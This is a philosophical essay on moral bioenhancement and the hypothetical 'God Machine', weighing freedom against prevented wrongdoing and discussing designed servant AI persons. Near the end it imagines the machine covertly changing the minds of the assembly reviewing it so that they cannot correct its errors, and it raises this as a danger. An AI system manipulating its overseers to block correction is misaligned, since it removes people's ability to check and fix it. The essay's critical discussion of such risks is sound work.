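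The machine could solve the problem by changing Victor's desires as well, and the revulsion in the 2012 story suggests that it does. His behaviour would then make sense to him. But the machine would be interfering with much more than a single intention, and it would be harder to say that it leaves people almost completely free.

A defender could reply that people usually have desires on both sides. Victor may hate his partner but also be fond of the man's children. If the machine briefly strengthened that fondness, he would put the poison away for a reason that was already his. This would make the change intelligible and give him a somewhat better claim to the new intention. But the machine would still have determined which desire he acted on, so he would not deserve the credit he would have earned by thinking of the children himself. Some would-be killers may also have no such desire for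 the machine to strengthen.

The machine could avoid the difficulty by making Victor forget the plan, as the 2016 version allows, because it would not have to give him a new intention. People often forget what they were about to do, and we find that intelligible. But Victor would still hate his partner and have the poison, so he might well think of the same plan the next morning.

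## How much freedom to give up to prevent how much wrongdoing

The God Machine, the imagined computer that changes people's minds before they commit grave wrongs, would keep Victor's partner alive. It would also take away everyone else's ability to murder, including that of the great majority who would never murder anyone. Philosophers have written more about whether such measures reduce freedom than about how much freedom is worth giving up. Specker and colleagues list 26 articles under the threat to individual freedom in their table of arguments about moral enhancement, and 11 under the claim that the benefits justify a trade-off.

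### What each side would give up

Harris would give up very little freedom. He writes that he would not wish to "sacrifice freedom for survival", though he admits that he might lack the courage when the time came. He does not object to stopping a wrongdoer in the act. He calls the passenger who jumped on the bomber over Detroit a hero, even though this restricted the bomber's freedom. He worries about measures that make wrongdoing impossible, when society could instead give people moral, legal and prudential reasons not to do it.

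How much the freedom to do wrong is worth depends on why it matters, and Pugh complains in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* that Harris often seems inconsistent about that. If it matters because virtue requires it, then removing only the ability to choose murder loses little of its value, since people can still choose whether to be honest, generous or loyal. But even that one restriction is serious if freedom matters because nobody else should limit what a person is able to decide.

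David DeGrazia thinks that freedom gives moral behaviour some of its value, but that moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. He thinks people mostly want a better world with better lives in it. He admits that he is asserting this rather than arguing for it, and he expects most readers to agree. He would accept moral enhancement that made people act 25 per cent less freely on average if it also ended war and starvation and gave everyone the basic necessities of life. Harris replied in *Taking liberties with free fall* (2014), where he describes himself as one of DeGrazia's main targets.

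DeGrazia's bargain is attractive partly because the reward is so large, and a quarter of a person's freedom is hard to define. If losing it meant feeling slightly more pressure in every choice, life might go on much as it does now, but people would lose far more if a quarter of their choices disappeared, including whom to marry and what work to do.

In DeGrazia's other, clearer example, a chip in a man's brain changes his mind whenever he forms an intention to rape someone or molest a child, and affects nothing else. DeGrazia thinks this freedom is no great loss. The chip might even leave the man freer overall, because he would stay out of prison.

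Persson and Savulescu similarly say that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so the machine may do it only to prevent something worse. In *Enharrisment*, they add that freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being. The balance can shift with circumstances. For example, if people began to commit a borderline wrong much more often, there would be a stronger case for adding it to the list of acts the machine prevents.

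### Ivan Karamazov's question

Harris wrote that he did not believe "everyone is much better off for the absence of evil". He also wrote that the God Machine would be a million times worse than Milton's God. Persson and Savulescu respond with the little girl in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose parents abused her. Her case makes Ivan ask whether knowing good and evil is worth such suffering. They suggest that reading Ivan's question might have made Harris less sure.

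The girl's case refutes the view that her parents' freedom was worth her suffering, but Harris doesn't have to hold that view. He could want the neighbours to break down the door and the courts to send the parents to prison, and still object to a machine that would also control every parent who would never hurt a child. To decide whether that machine is worth having, we have to compare the girl's suffering with a loss spread over a great many people, not just her parents.

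Later in the same conversation, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to build a world in which everyone was happy in the end, if doing so required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says no. If no amount of happiness could justify the child's death, perhaps no amount of freedom could either. In that case, the machine would be worth having even if it saved only one child.

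Someone could reply that Alyosha is refusing to build a world on torture, whereas a government that declines to install the God Machine tortures nobody. This reply is awkward for Harris, because he says that allowing something to happen can determine the state of the world as effectively as acting does, and he devoted an earlier book, *Violence and Responsibility*, to our responsibility for harms we could have prevented.

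### The victims' freedom

The philosopher James Sterba argued in 2019, against the free will defence, that freedom itself is a reason to restrain people like the girl's parents. When one person assaults another, anyone able to intervene must either leave the attacker free or protect the victim's freedom from assault. A just state protects the victim, because her freedom matters more. Sterba's main example is Matthew Shepard, a young American whose killers beat him and left him to die in 1998. The freedom the killers gained was far less important than the freedom Shepard lost. God could therefore have increased important freedom in the world by stopping them, and Sterba concludes that the value of freedom can't explain why God didn't.

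Sterba calls the freedoms that a just state would protect "significant", but Plantinga uses "significant freedom" to mean a power to choose between right and wrong. Freedom from assault is the absence of a harm, not a power to choose. A defender of Plantinga can reply that anyone who compares the attacker's freedom with the evil of the assault has already counted what the victim suffers, so calling it a "loss of freedom" adds nothing to the comparison.

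This is a good reply for some crimes. A man whose wallet is stolen can still choose between right and wrong as well as before. But a murdered man can't choose anything, and a slave has far fewer choices than a free person. So even if we count only the kind of freedom Plantinga values, stopping a murder takes one option from the murderer and may save decades of choices for the victim.

A defender can also say that preventing one murder would have changed the situations many other people later faced, and might have made the world worse. This may be enough to show that God's existence is consistent with the murder. But it gives a police officer no reason to let a murder happen, since for all she knows, letting it happen would make the world worse.

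### Thirteen hours a year

Sterba compares attackers with their victims. Blocking everyone also affects people who are neither attackers nor victims, and a hypothetical example can show how much their loss would have to matter.

Suppose a device makes a million people unable to decide to commit murder. It prevents 50 murders a year, each of which would have taken 30 years of life from the victim, and has no other effects. It saves 1,500 years of life annually, or about 13 hours for each of the million people. The device is worthwhile only if the freedom each person loses in a year is worth less to them than 13 hours of life.

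Over 60 years, this adds up to about 33 days. Few people would give up a month of their lives to remain able to commit murder. But if the device also had to read their thoughts, some might give up a month to be rid of it. So the answer depends heavily on whether we count only the lost option or also the means of removing it.

The 13 hours is also the average person's expected loss from murder each year, since her chance of being murdered is 1 in 20,000 and one twenty-thousandth of 30 years is about 13 hours. Someone who knew nothing about her own risk could think of the device as a kind of insurance. But a woman with a violent husband would gain far more from it than a hermit, though both would lose the same option.

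The calculation so far assumes that the device never makes a mistake. Let k be the number of murders it prevents and L the years of life that each would have cost. Let w be the number of wrongful blocks and d the harm done by each, also measured in years of life. If there are N people and the freedom each loses in a year is worth c, the device is worthwhile when

kL − wd > Nc

Suppose that each year the device also blocks one in every thousand people who had no thought of murder, which is about 1,000 wrongful blocks, or 20 for every murder prevented. If each wrongful block is as bad as losing half a year of life, together they are as bad as losing 500 years, and the break-even point falls to just under 9 hours. If each is as bad as losing two years, perhaps because many of them stop people from defending themselves, the device does more harm than good even if the ability to murder has no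 value.

Harris fears something worse than isolated mistakes. He argues that a God Machine would have to be able to think for itself, and that it might decide people fall into temptation through their eyes and the pleasures of the flesh. It might then make all future children blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. This is far-fetched, but a failure that affects everybody can matter even if it is unlikely. If the device had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of harming every person as much as losing two years of life would, the expected annual loss would be 2,000 years of life, which is more than the murders would have taken.

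A device that covered all of humanity might also prevent its extinction. Suppose it prevents murders at the same rate and reduces the yearly risk that somebody deliberately wipes out the human race by 1 in 10,000. If people have 40 years left to live on average, that reduction in risk is worth another 35 hours of life per person per year.

| What the device does | Most that each person's lost freedom can be worth per year |
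|---|---|
| Prevents 50 murders per million people | 13 hours |
| Does the same, with 1,000 wrongful blocks as bad as losing half a year | 9 hours |
| Does the same, with 1,000 wrongful blocks as bad as losing two years | Nothing, since the device does more harm than good |
| Makes no mistakes, prevents the murders and cuts the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 | 48 hours |

The last row leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Counting them would make the figure vastly higher. But nobody knows how much such a device would reduce the risk, and if we multiply even a tiny reduction by trillions of future lives, almost any restriction will seem worthwhile. The device could also create a new risk, because a single fault might affect every human brain at once. If it added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of extinction, this part of the gain would disappear.

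Extinction also raises a problem for Harris's refusal to trade freedom for survival, because if everyone dies, nobody is free. The refusal makes sense if the survivors would be so unfree that their lives were hardly worth living, but losing only the power to commit murder would not make them that unfree. Harris also quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wonders whether civilisation can be kept safe without sacrificing "too much" privacy, diversity and individualism. Harris shares the worry and adds liberty and autonomy to the list, but worrying about losing too much suggests that some smaller loss would be acceptable.

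### Freedom that does not add up

Some people will object to measuring freedom in hours. If freedom has lexical priority over life, no number of murders could justify the device. But someone who ranks freedom this highly should also care about the choices the 50 victims would have made, so the ranking doesn't obviously favour leaving murderers alone. It does so only if taking an option away from a living person is worse than letting someone die and lose every option.

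Refusing to add up different people's losses can also favour the device. Suppose that no number of small losses to different people can outweigh one person's death. Then we should compare what a murder victim loses with what any single wearer of the device loses, and the victim's loss is far greater. The device would then be worth having even if it saved only one life a year among a billion people.

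This is hard to accept, because the same reasoning would require everyone to give up driving for pleasure, since no single driver's enjoyment is worth a pedestrian's life. Most people think that small benefits to many drivers can together justify some risk to life. If so, small losses of freedom can also add up, and the number of people who wear the device matters.

### What the law already takes away

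Harris compares living under the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer that it is more like living under laws. Laws in decent states restrict what people may do but leave them so much freedom that nobody would call them slaves. They concede that the machine goes further, because a law against murder takes away the freedom to commit it but leaves the ability, while the machine removes both.

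In practice, the state sometimes removes the ability as well. Koons, in *Theism and the Criminalization of Sin*, points out that prisoners who can't get drugs are not free to choose whether to take them. He adds that penalties for repeat offenders rise until they are meant to coerce people rather than merely discourage them. Airport security does something similar to people who have committed no crime. Everybody takes off their shoes so that a very few people can't carry a bomb onto a plane, the same sort of trade-off as in the invented example.

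But courts send people to prison for what they have done, whereas the device would restrict everyone in advance. Airport security, unlike the device, does not interfere with travellers' minds. Most laws only threaten punishment, so people can still disobey a law that is wrong. People who sheltered runaway slaves in the United States broke the law, which they could not have done if a machine had enforced it perfectly.

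This is a strong reason not to make every illegal act impossible, but a weaker objection to blocking only the gravest wrongs. It is hard to imagine a just cause that would require anyone to torture a child. Killing is a harder case, because someone might have to kill a tyrant to stop a massacre. The device might wrongly block this as murder and so allow the massacre to happen.

### Whether people need grave wrongs to learn from

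Harris also objected that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Koons quotes the philosopher Frank Dilley, who made a related point about God. Dilley says that if people could not do dreadful things to one another, they could never regret having done them, and that such regret builds character.

This argument requires actual wrongdoing, not just the ability to do wrong. Nobody can regret a murder that he was able to commit but didn't. For the lesson to work, somebody has to commit the murder, so the victim dies for the murderer's moral education, and the murderer may not learn anything from it.

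Most people learn that murder is wrong without committing murder. Harris's own account of moral education helps explain how. It says that children should learn not only to understand but to experience in imagination what it is like to be on the receiving end of other people's conduct. People can also learn a great deal from a massacre by reading about it.

We can recognise that an act would be wrong even if nobody has ever been able to do it. Nobody can torture a person for a thousand years, for example, but we know it would be terrible. This is a reply to a defender of Harris who might worry that people would stop understanding why murder was wrong if nobody could commit it for many generations. People under the device would also have the historical record and the lesser wrongs that Persson and Savulescu leave them free to commit. A man who steals from a friend and sees how much it hurts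 her learns something about betrayal that would also help him understand worse wrongs.

### If God permits evil, may people prevent it?

Some believers say God permits murder because freedom is valuable. But if freedom is valuable enough for God not to stop murderers, perhaps the police should not stop them either.

Koons thinks the argument does limit what the state may do, but only where nobody else gets hurt. He argues that these believers should oppose laws against what he calls *Millian sins*, after the philosopher John Stuart Mill. These are acts that are wrong, at least for the sake of argument, but do not directly harm anyone else, such as private drug use. If God tolerates monstrous evils for the sake of freedom, it is hard to see how believers could think freedom less important than stopping a man from taking drugs at home.

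Koons applies this even to people who harm themselves. Believers often say that a world without serious harm would have little room for courage or compassion. By the same reasoning, a law that kept everyone from becoming addicted would deprive people of the chance to recover heroically and their friends of the chance to help.

Many believers accept both the free will explanation of evil and laws that enforce morality. Koons reports an October 2016 survey of 5,159 American adults, of whom 3,178 said they believed in a personal God who created the universe. A quarter of these believers both agreed that a state should be allowed to ban activities just because society considers them immoral and chose free will as the reason God allows murder and rape. The result depended heavily on the wording. In a pilot survey that worded the legal question slightly differently, 48 per cent of believers held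 both views.

Koons treats murder differently, because people may defend themselves against an attacker and the state may defend them. He also considers the objection that God's reason for not interfering need not be a reason for human beings. He answers that God was deciding whether to create free people, so the decision depended on how valuable freedom is, and this value gives everyone a reason not to interfere.

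This makes his permission for self-defence harder to explain. If the victim's life outweighs the attacker's freedom when a police officer decides, it should also do so when God decides, unless the two differ in some other way, and believers can suggest several such differences.

One reply is that God can make up for what the victim suffers. A teacher who sees a bully in the playground has to step in early, because she can't undo a serious injury. If she could heal every injury completely, she would have less reason to restrict the bully. God, unlike a police officer, might be able to give a murder victim an afterlife so good that her life as a whole lost nothing. The reply assumes that restricting a wrongdoer is itself wrong unless there is no other way to look after the victim, and many people will doubt this when the wrongdoer is torturing a child. Sterba objects that it would still have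 been better if the evil had never happened.

Another difference is that a being that prevented every grave wrong would in effect govern the world, while a neighbour who breaks down one door to rescue a child would not. Such a being might need people's consent to govern them. If this excuses God for not intervening, it also counts against the God Machine, which would have the same sort of power over everyone.

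Believers can also say, as Swinburne does, that God left human beings responsible for one another. In that case, God wanted the girl's neighbours to have the choice of rescuing her, and believers have good reason to praise them for doing so. Believers could still oppose a device that made such rescues unnecessary.

Persson and Savulescu, by contrast, think that if God permits people to torture innocent children, this is a reason to doubt that he is perfectly good. They count it in the machine's favour that it would prevent the torture.

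### Better worlds that nobody may impose

If the numbers favour the device, the world would be better with it, at least by that measure, but someone would still have to put it into a million people's brains.

On some views of morality, restraining a person is wrong unless a weightier duty requires it. If Bob is attacking my child, I may hold him down because I have a duty to protect her, without working out whether doing so will increase the total amount of freedom in the world. The same duty justifies force against the parents in Ivan's story. It does not obviously justify anything against their neighbour, who has never hurt anyone. It would be wrong for a surgeon to implant the device in the neighbour while she is asleep, even if the expected benefit to other people is greater than her loss.

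This gives Harris a better argument than the claim that freedom is more precious than life. He could accept that the device would make the world better and still deny that anyone may install it.

Persson and Savulescu say that a right to autonomy should not include a right to commit atrocities. They are surely correct, but that doesn't mean others may use any means to make atrocities impossible. A burglar has no right to enter my house, and I may lock my door to keep him out, but I may not break the legs of everyone on my street in case one of them is a burglar. Yet most people accept that the state may search innocent travellers and quarantine people who might have an infectious disease. So it matters whether changing someone's brain is more like an airport search or surgery without consent.

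People may also have to tolerate a world that is worse than one they could bring about. Suppose the million people voted against the device, and about 50 people died the following year whom it would have saved. A government could have saved them by installing the device secretly, but many of us would think it had to respect the vote. The victims could fairly reply that they never agreed to die for other people's freedom, and some of them would be children too young to vote.

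A government might also have reason to hold back because it can't be sure of getting the device it wants. Sparrow accepts that moral enhancement might in theory be worth having even if it threatened freedom. But he argues that if a biomedical technology could shape behaviour, people would be much more likely to use it for ill than for good.

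## Control by others and by one's earlier self

Lena has always been gentle. Her brother Paul was quick-tempered until a state clinic secretly gave him a drug that made him exactly as gentle as she is. They now have the same feelings, respond to the same reasons and face the same options, so if Lena acts freely when she walks away from an argument, Paul seems to as well. Many people would still object to what the clinic did, because it decided for Paul what sort of man he would be.

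Their objection concerns *relational freedom*, which is freedom from control by another's will. Two people can have identical minds even if only one of them is free in this sense. Sparrow, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, says the real concern about moral enhancement is "political not metaphysical".

Critics who appeal to relational freedom can avoid an argument that causes trouble for other critics. Persson and Savulescu hold that women are by nature more altruistic than men and no less free. If so, a drug that made men equally altruistic should not make them less free either. Harris agrees about women's freedom and has himself proposed a "radical feminization of men", which Persson and Savulescu call a rather crude form of the enhancement they defend. Pugh points out that someone who values relational freedom can accept this claim about women and still object to the drug.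 The objection applies to Paul because the clinic made him gentle, but it doesn't apply to Lena because nobody made her that way.

### Whose desire is it?

On Frankfurt's theory, Paul is free if he is glad to act on his new gentleness. *Externalists* object that the theory leaves out how he acquired it. If a hypnotist made a woman want to give away her savings, and also made her glad to want this, few people would call her gift a free choice.

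Externalists disagree about which histories matter. Pugh reports that, for DeGrazia, a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, provided this does not result mainly from influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection. Paul might read the clinic's file and be relieved that somebody had dealt with his temper, in which case his new desires could be his own. Other externalists say that brainwashing makes a desire inauthentic even if the victim doesn't mind, and some would say the same of a desire caused by a psychiatric disorder. On the relational view, only control by another person counts, so Paul's relational freedom would be intact if a stroke had made him gentle.

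This would be strange if relational freedom were an ability, since Paul can do exactly the same things after the drug as after the stroke. It makes more sense as a complaint about how people treat one another. Someone whose wallet is stolen loses as much as someone whose wallet falls into a river, but has also been wronged.

### Products and equals

Hauskeller's reason for taking this wrong so seriously comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who was writing about parents choosing their children's genes. Habermas attaches great importance to *communicative action*, in which people try to reach a shared understanding by making claims that the others can accept or dispute. He thinks human dignity depends on relations of mutual respect and is not something people have by nature. A daughter can argue with her parents about the religion they taught her, but she was not there to argue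 when they chose her genes, and that choice made them her designers.

Hauskeller extends the worry to moral enhancement, which would make even a kinder person the product of others rather than their equal.

Sparrow uses the same idea to separate enhancement from moral education. A teacher who tells a boy not to hit his sister must be ready to explain why, and the boy might raise an objection that changes the teacher's mind. Sparrow thinks this holds even for infants, who can't yet argue, because their parents still owe them reasons they should accept. A doctor who changes the boy's brain with a drug treats him as an object and only has to ask whether the drug works. Sparrow thinks this difference would remain even if the lesson and the drug had exactly the same effects on the brain.

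Danaher and Sarah Chan reply that genes and upbringing shape everyone. Paul did not choose his bad temper, which he may have got from a father who shouted, so the clinic did not replace a character he had made for himself. Hauskeller could answer that genes have no will and so control nobody. But parents do have wills, and they spend years deliberately shaping their children's values.

Education also begins with great inequality, since parents and teachers decide what a child learns and she can't leave. Yet if they teach her well, she grows up to be their equal and may reject much of what they taught her. An enhancement could have the same purpose. A drug that calmed an angry boy enough to follow an argument might help him become his teachers' equal, whereas one that made him agree with whatever they told him would prevent that.

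A third reply addresses the complaint that enhancement imposes other people's idea of goodness. Danaher and Chan answer that people always work out standards of goodness with others. This is true, but it also gives Habermas some support, because Paul had no part in making the standard that the clinic applied to him and could not dispute it.

Sparrow admits in a note that Habermas may exaggerate how much of moral education is conversation and overlook how much is "brute conditioning". Harris says that humans and animals have relied on socialisation, education and parental supervision for millennia, and animals don't give each other reasons. Sparrow replies that he is describing the logic of each kind of intervention, not how often people follow it. But if a readiness to give reasons is enough to set education apart, a drug treatment could share that feature, because a clinic could publish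 its reasons, answer objections and stop the treatment if it lost the argument.

### The parity principle and Pugh's dilemma

The philosopher Neil Levy proposed a *parity principle*, under which we should judge direct interventions in the brain by the same standards as traditional ways of influencing minds. As Pugh explains it, we should look at an intervention's benefits and drawbacks, broadly understood, and not at what kind of intervention it is. Anyone who condemns a drug must therefore also condemn a traditional method with the same benefits and drawbacks, or find a morally important difference between them.

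Douglas argues similarly, describing a man who keeps being unfaithful and hurting people close to him, and who decides to avoid places where he is likely to be tempted. Nobody objects to this. Harris says it differs from taking a drug because the man acts on his own understanding of what causes his desires, and out of respect for other people. Pugh answers that a man who took a pill for the same reasons would understand just as much. And if somebody else arranged the man's life to keep him from temptation without consulting him, his own understanding would play no part.

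As an example of such an arrangement, Pugh describes a naval correctional unit that painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink after some studies suggested that the shade makes people less aggressive. Violent confrontations fell, though the paint may not have been responsible. Nobody reasoned with the prisoners, and the colour was supposed to work whether or not they agreed, yet few people would think the navy did anything terrible by trying it. Pugh also mentions preventive detention, in which the state keeps holding people after they have served their sentences because they might offend again. This takes away much more freedom of action than a drug that only weakened their aggression would.

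These cases create a dilemma. If relational freedom has only modest value, preventing assaults may well outweigh it, and the clinic was perhaps right to treat Paul. If it is the foundation of morality, as Hauskeller thinks, it can outweigh preventing the assaults, but then the pink cells undermine the foundation of morality too. Moral education raises the same problem, because the more wrong it is to shape people without first persuading them, the harder it is to excuse parents who praise a two-year-old for sharing her toys.

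Pugh leaves open the possibility of finding a difference that matters. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel suggest that people have most control over influences they can perceive. A prisoner can see the pink wall and turn away from it, but he can't see a drug in his blood. But perception doesn't seem to be what matters. The prisoner may have no idea what the colour is for, while a patient whose doctor has explained a drug can anticipate its effects and allow for them. The images of poverty flashed on Douglas's television reach the brain through the eyes, yet the viewer never notices them.

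Whether an influence is objectionable seems to depend on whether people can find out about it, resist it and get rid of it. These are benefits and drawbacks, so the parity principle allows us to count them. A secret, permanent implant does badly on all three counts, and so does a cult that isolates its members for years without touching their brains. A mild drug that wears off by evening, taken by someone who knows what it does, is closer to the pink paint. On this version of the objection, the clinic wronged Paul by treating him in secret, but biomedical enhancement is not wrong in itself.

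### Tying oneself to the mast

If the objection to enhancement is that it lets others control us, it may not apply to people who choose enhancement for themselves. When Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast, the ropes enforce his own decision. Sparrow accepts this. He says that such cases involve, at worst, "the tyranny of an earlier self over a later self", to which he thinks people have a right within limits. He adds that binding one's later self takes no advanced neuroscience, since Odysseus could have drunk too much wine to stand up and reach the helm. In his 2008 paper, Douglas similarly doubts that restricting one's freedom to have bad motives is a problem if one chooses the restriction oneself.

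Eberl and Ajibola (2025), in *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?*, are wary of moral bioenhancement in general, but they think the best case for it is as a remedy for weakness of will. Suppose a woman wants to be patient with her father, who has dementia, but keeps shouting at him. A drug that helped her act as she already wished would bring her desires into line with one another. Eberl and Ajibola insist that people who need such treatment should receive it without secrecy or coercion. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield, by contrast, has argued that if moral bioenhancement were compulsory, governments should administer it covertly. This would avoid resistance and, as Eberl and Ajibola put it, preserve the illusion of autonomy. Covert treatment would be the worst arrangement for relational freedom, because people cannot challenge a treatment they do not know about.

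Hauskeller compares voluntary enhancement to a contract of slavery, which suggests that people who accept enhancement choose freely for the last time. Danaher answers that every choice binds a later self. A woman who has a child at twenty restricts what she can do at thirty, and a man who spends ten years training as a surgeon can't get those years back to become a violinist.

Danaher's answer shows that binding a later self is not wrong in general, but slavery also puts the slave under a master, who can give new orders every day. A woman who takes a pill each morning has no master, and she can stop if she dislikes the result. Hauskeller's comparison would be much more apt if she had an implant that a company could adjust remotely, however willingly she had agreed to it.

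Being able to stop is not always an advantage. A drug that a violent man could skip whenever he was angry would give his family little protection, just as the ropes would have been useless if Odysseus could have untied them. But Odysseus was bound only until the ship had passed the Sirens, and then he could judge for himself whether he had been wise. A permanent change of values removes this check, because a man's approval of a treatment is poor evidence that he chose well if the treatment made him approve of it. Some religious conversions raise the same problem, and people have a right to convert, but the problem is a reason to begin with a reversible change.

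### The robot that wants to do the ironing

Nobody consents to their first desires. An especially clear example, which Danaher borrows from the philosopher Steve Petersen, is a robot built to want to do the ironing. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2013, Danaher summarised Petersen as arguing that robots could be persons, that people could design them as dedicated servants, and that doing so might not wrong them.

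In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make any kind of person, from metal or from living cells, at the push of a button. One button makes a person much like us, another someone who loves mathematics, another someone who loves helping people, and another someone whose greatest joy is freshly folded laundry. Petersen asks at which button we begin to do wrong. Evolution might one day produce people born loving mathematics or helping others, and nobody would call them unfree. The machine could make exact duplicates of them, so he thinks it would be odd to call the duplicates unfree. If a strong inborn desire to do mathematics leaves a person free, an equally strong desire to do laundry should too.

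Petersen also denies that the laundry robot would be a mere means to our ends, since it would be pursuing its own. If it ever reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, it would be wrong to make it carry on. If people stopped wearing clothes, we would have a duty to provide it with dirty ones. The robot also could not complain that its makers should have given it nobler desires, because if they had pressed the button for a sculptor, they would have made somebody else instead.

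A defender of relational freedom will reject the argument from duplicates, because Lena and Paul have the same character and only Paul has a complaint. But Paul was somebody before the clinic treated him. The robot has no earlier self whose wishes anyone overrode, so any complaint must be about the designing itself. Pruss (2026) makes this complaint about digital persons, arguing that nobody has a right to control another person by designing their basic purposes. He would object even if the makers only wanted the person to live its own free life, because they would still be imposing a purpose on it. This seems too strict, since many parents have children in the hope that they will live free lives of their own. Pruss's objection is stronger when the makers also choose what will make their creation happy.

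In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that it can be wrong to make an artificial person even if that person is happy. His example is Klara, the narrator of a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, an artificial companion who wants nothing more than to serve the girl her owners bought her for. Schwitzgebel calls making such a person "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity", because her makers left her unable to value herself as anyone's equal. To the objection that Klara would rather exist than not, he replies with the example of a couple who have a child only on the condition that they will give him a happy life and painlessly kill him when he is nine. The boy might also prefer this life to never existing, but his parents still act wrongly.

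The boy's case shows that a life worth living does not excuse whatever its makers do. It doesn't show that making Klara is nearly as bad, and Schwitzgebel allows that it may not be. His objection also doesn't apply to every robot that likes ironing. He describes a man named Cam who enjoys cleaning a university cafeteria and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle. Cam would leave if his employer treated him badly enough, and a robot with the same attitude would not lack self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, add that such beings would need the freedom to explore values other than the ones we might impose. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, is stricter and argues that designing any being with moral status to be a willing servant would violate its autonomy.

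Schwitzgebel says that human beings must also be free to adopt values their parents find obnoxious and to rebel if people treat them badly enough. This gives a useful test for moral enhancement. Someone whose treatment made her unwilling to attack the innocent could still reject her doctors' other opinions and stand up to them, but Alex, who licks the boots of a man who has just hurt him, could not. Petersen is not sure that all the buttons he defends are permissible, and sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is "ethically fishy". He gives the feeling little weight because people have so often felt the same way about those who were merely different from them.

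### Who controls the controller

Sparrow's comparison of life under the God Machine with slavery under a kind master comes from Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as *non-domination*, where nobody has the power to interfere with you as they please. Sparrow points out that a machine able to stop murderers could use the same techniques to control anybody's motives, and concludes that it takes away people's freedom altogether. But the police could also arrest almost anyone, and people in decent states are not their slaves, partly because citizens can take the police to court, vote out the politicians in charge of them and change the law. Whether the machine dominates people therefore depends on whether they can control it.

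Harris doubts that they could. He asks how the machine would be "regulated, challenged, or even reviewed", as the institutions of a liberal democracy can be. Persson and Savulescu did not discuss this when they first described the machine, but in 2016 they suggested that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, would stay permanently on a black list. Others would stay on a white list of acts the machine must always permit. The machine would stop members of the assembly who were about to move an act off either list.

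Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but they reply that democracies make mistakes, giving the example that Germans elected Hitler in 1933. In fact, the president appointed Hitler, whose party had the most seats but not a majority. A better example of the danger they have in mind is the German parliament's vote that March to let his government make laws without it. Permanent limits on what a majority may do are also familiar. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity.

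But Germans can argue about what that clause means, and judges can correct a bad interpretation. Suppose the God Machine decides that invading soldiers are innocent because their government conscripted them, and therefore prevents the defenders from firing. The assembly meets to correct this. The machine classifies the proposal as an attempt to remove the killing of innocent people from the black list, so it changes the members' minds, and they believe they reconsidered on their own. This is the most serious form of Harris's worry, because the people meant to review the machine could no longer trust their own judgment of it.

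Someone would also have to write the lists before the machine was running. Sparrow asks why we should trust people to use moral enhancement well if, as Persson and Savulescu think, human beings are not good enough to handle the technology they already have. An authoritarian government would find it easier to make its citizens docile than to make them good. Even a democratic one would have to decide how to weigh altruism against a sense of justice, and so would impose the majority's view of morality on everyone else. Sparrow also expects dictators to welcome a bogus science of enhancement that certified them as morally superior.

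Sparrow concludes that moral enhancement is too dangerous unless citizens are educated and respect one another's rights, and that it is most likely unnecessary if they do. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is less convincing for the danger that worries Persson and Savulescu most, because a country full of such citizens might still contain one person who wanted to release a deadly virus.

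The white list would give some protection against the abuses Sparrow fears. If the list had originally included criticism of the government, no later majority could have the machine suppress it. Persson and Savulescu could answer Harris more fully by forbidding the machine to alter the minds of assembly members while they were discussing the machine. The members could then correct its mistakes, but they would also be free to vote for an atrocity.
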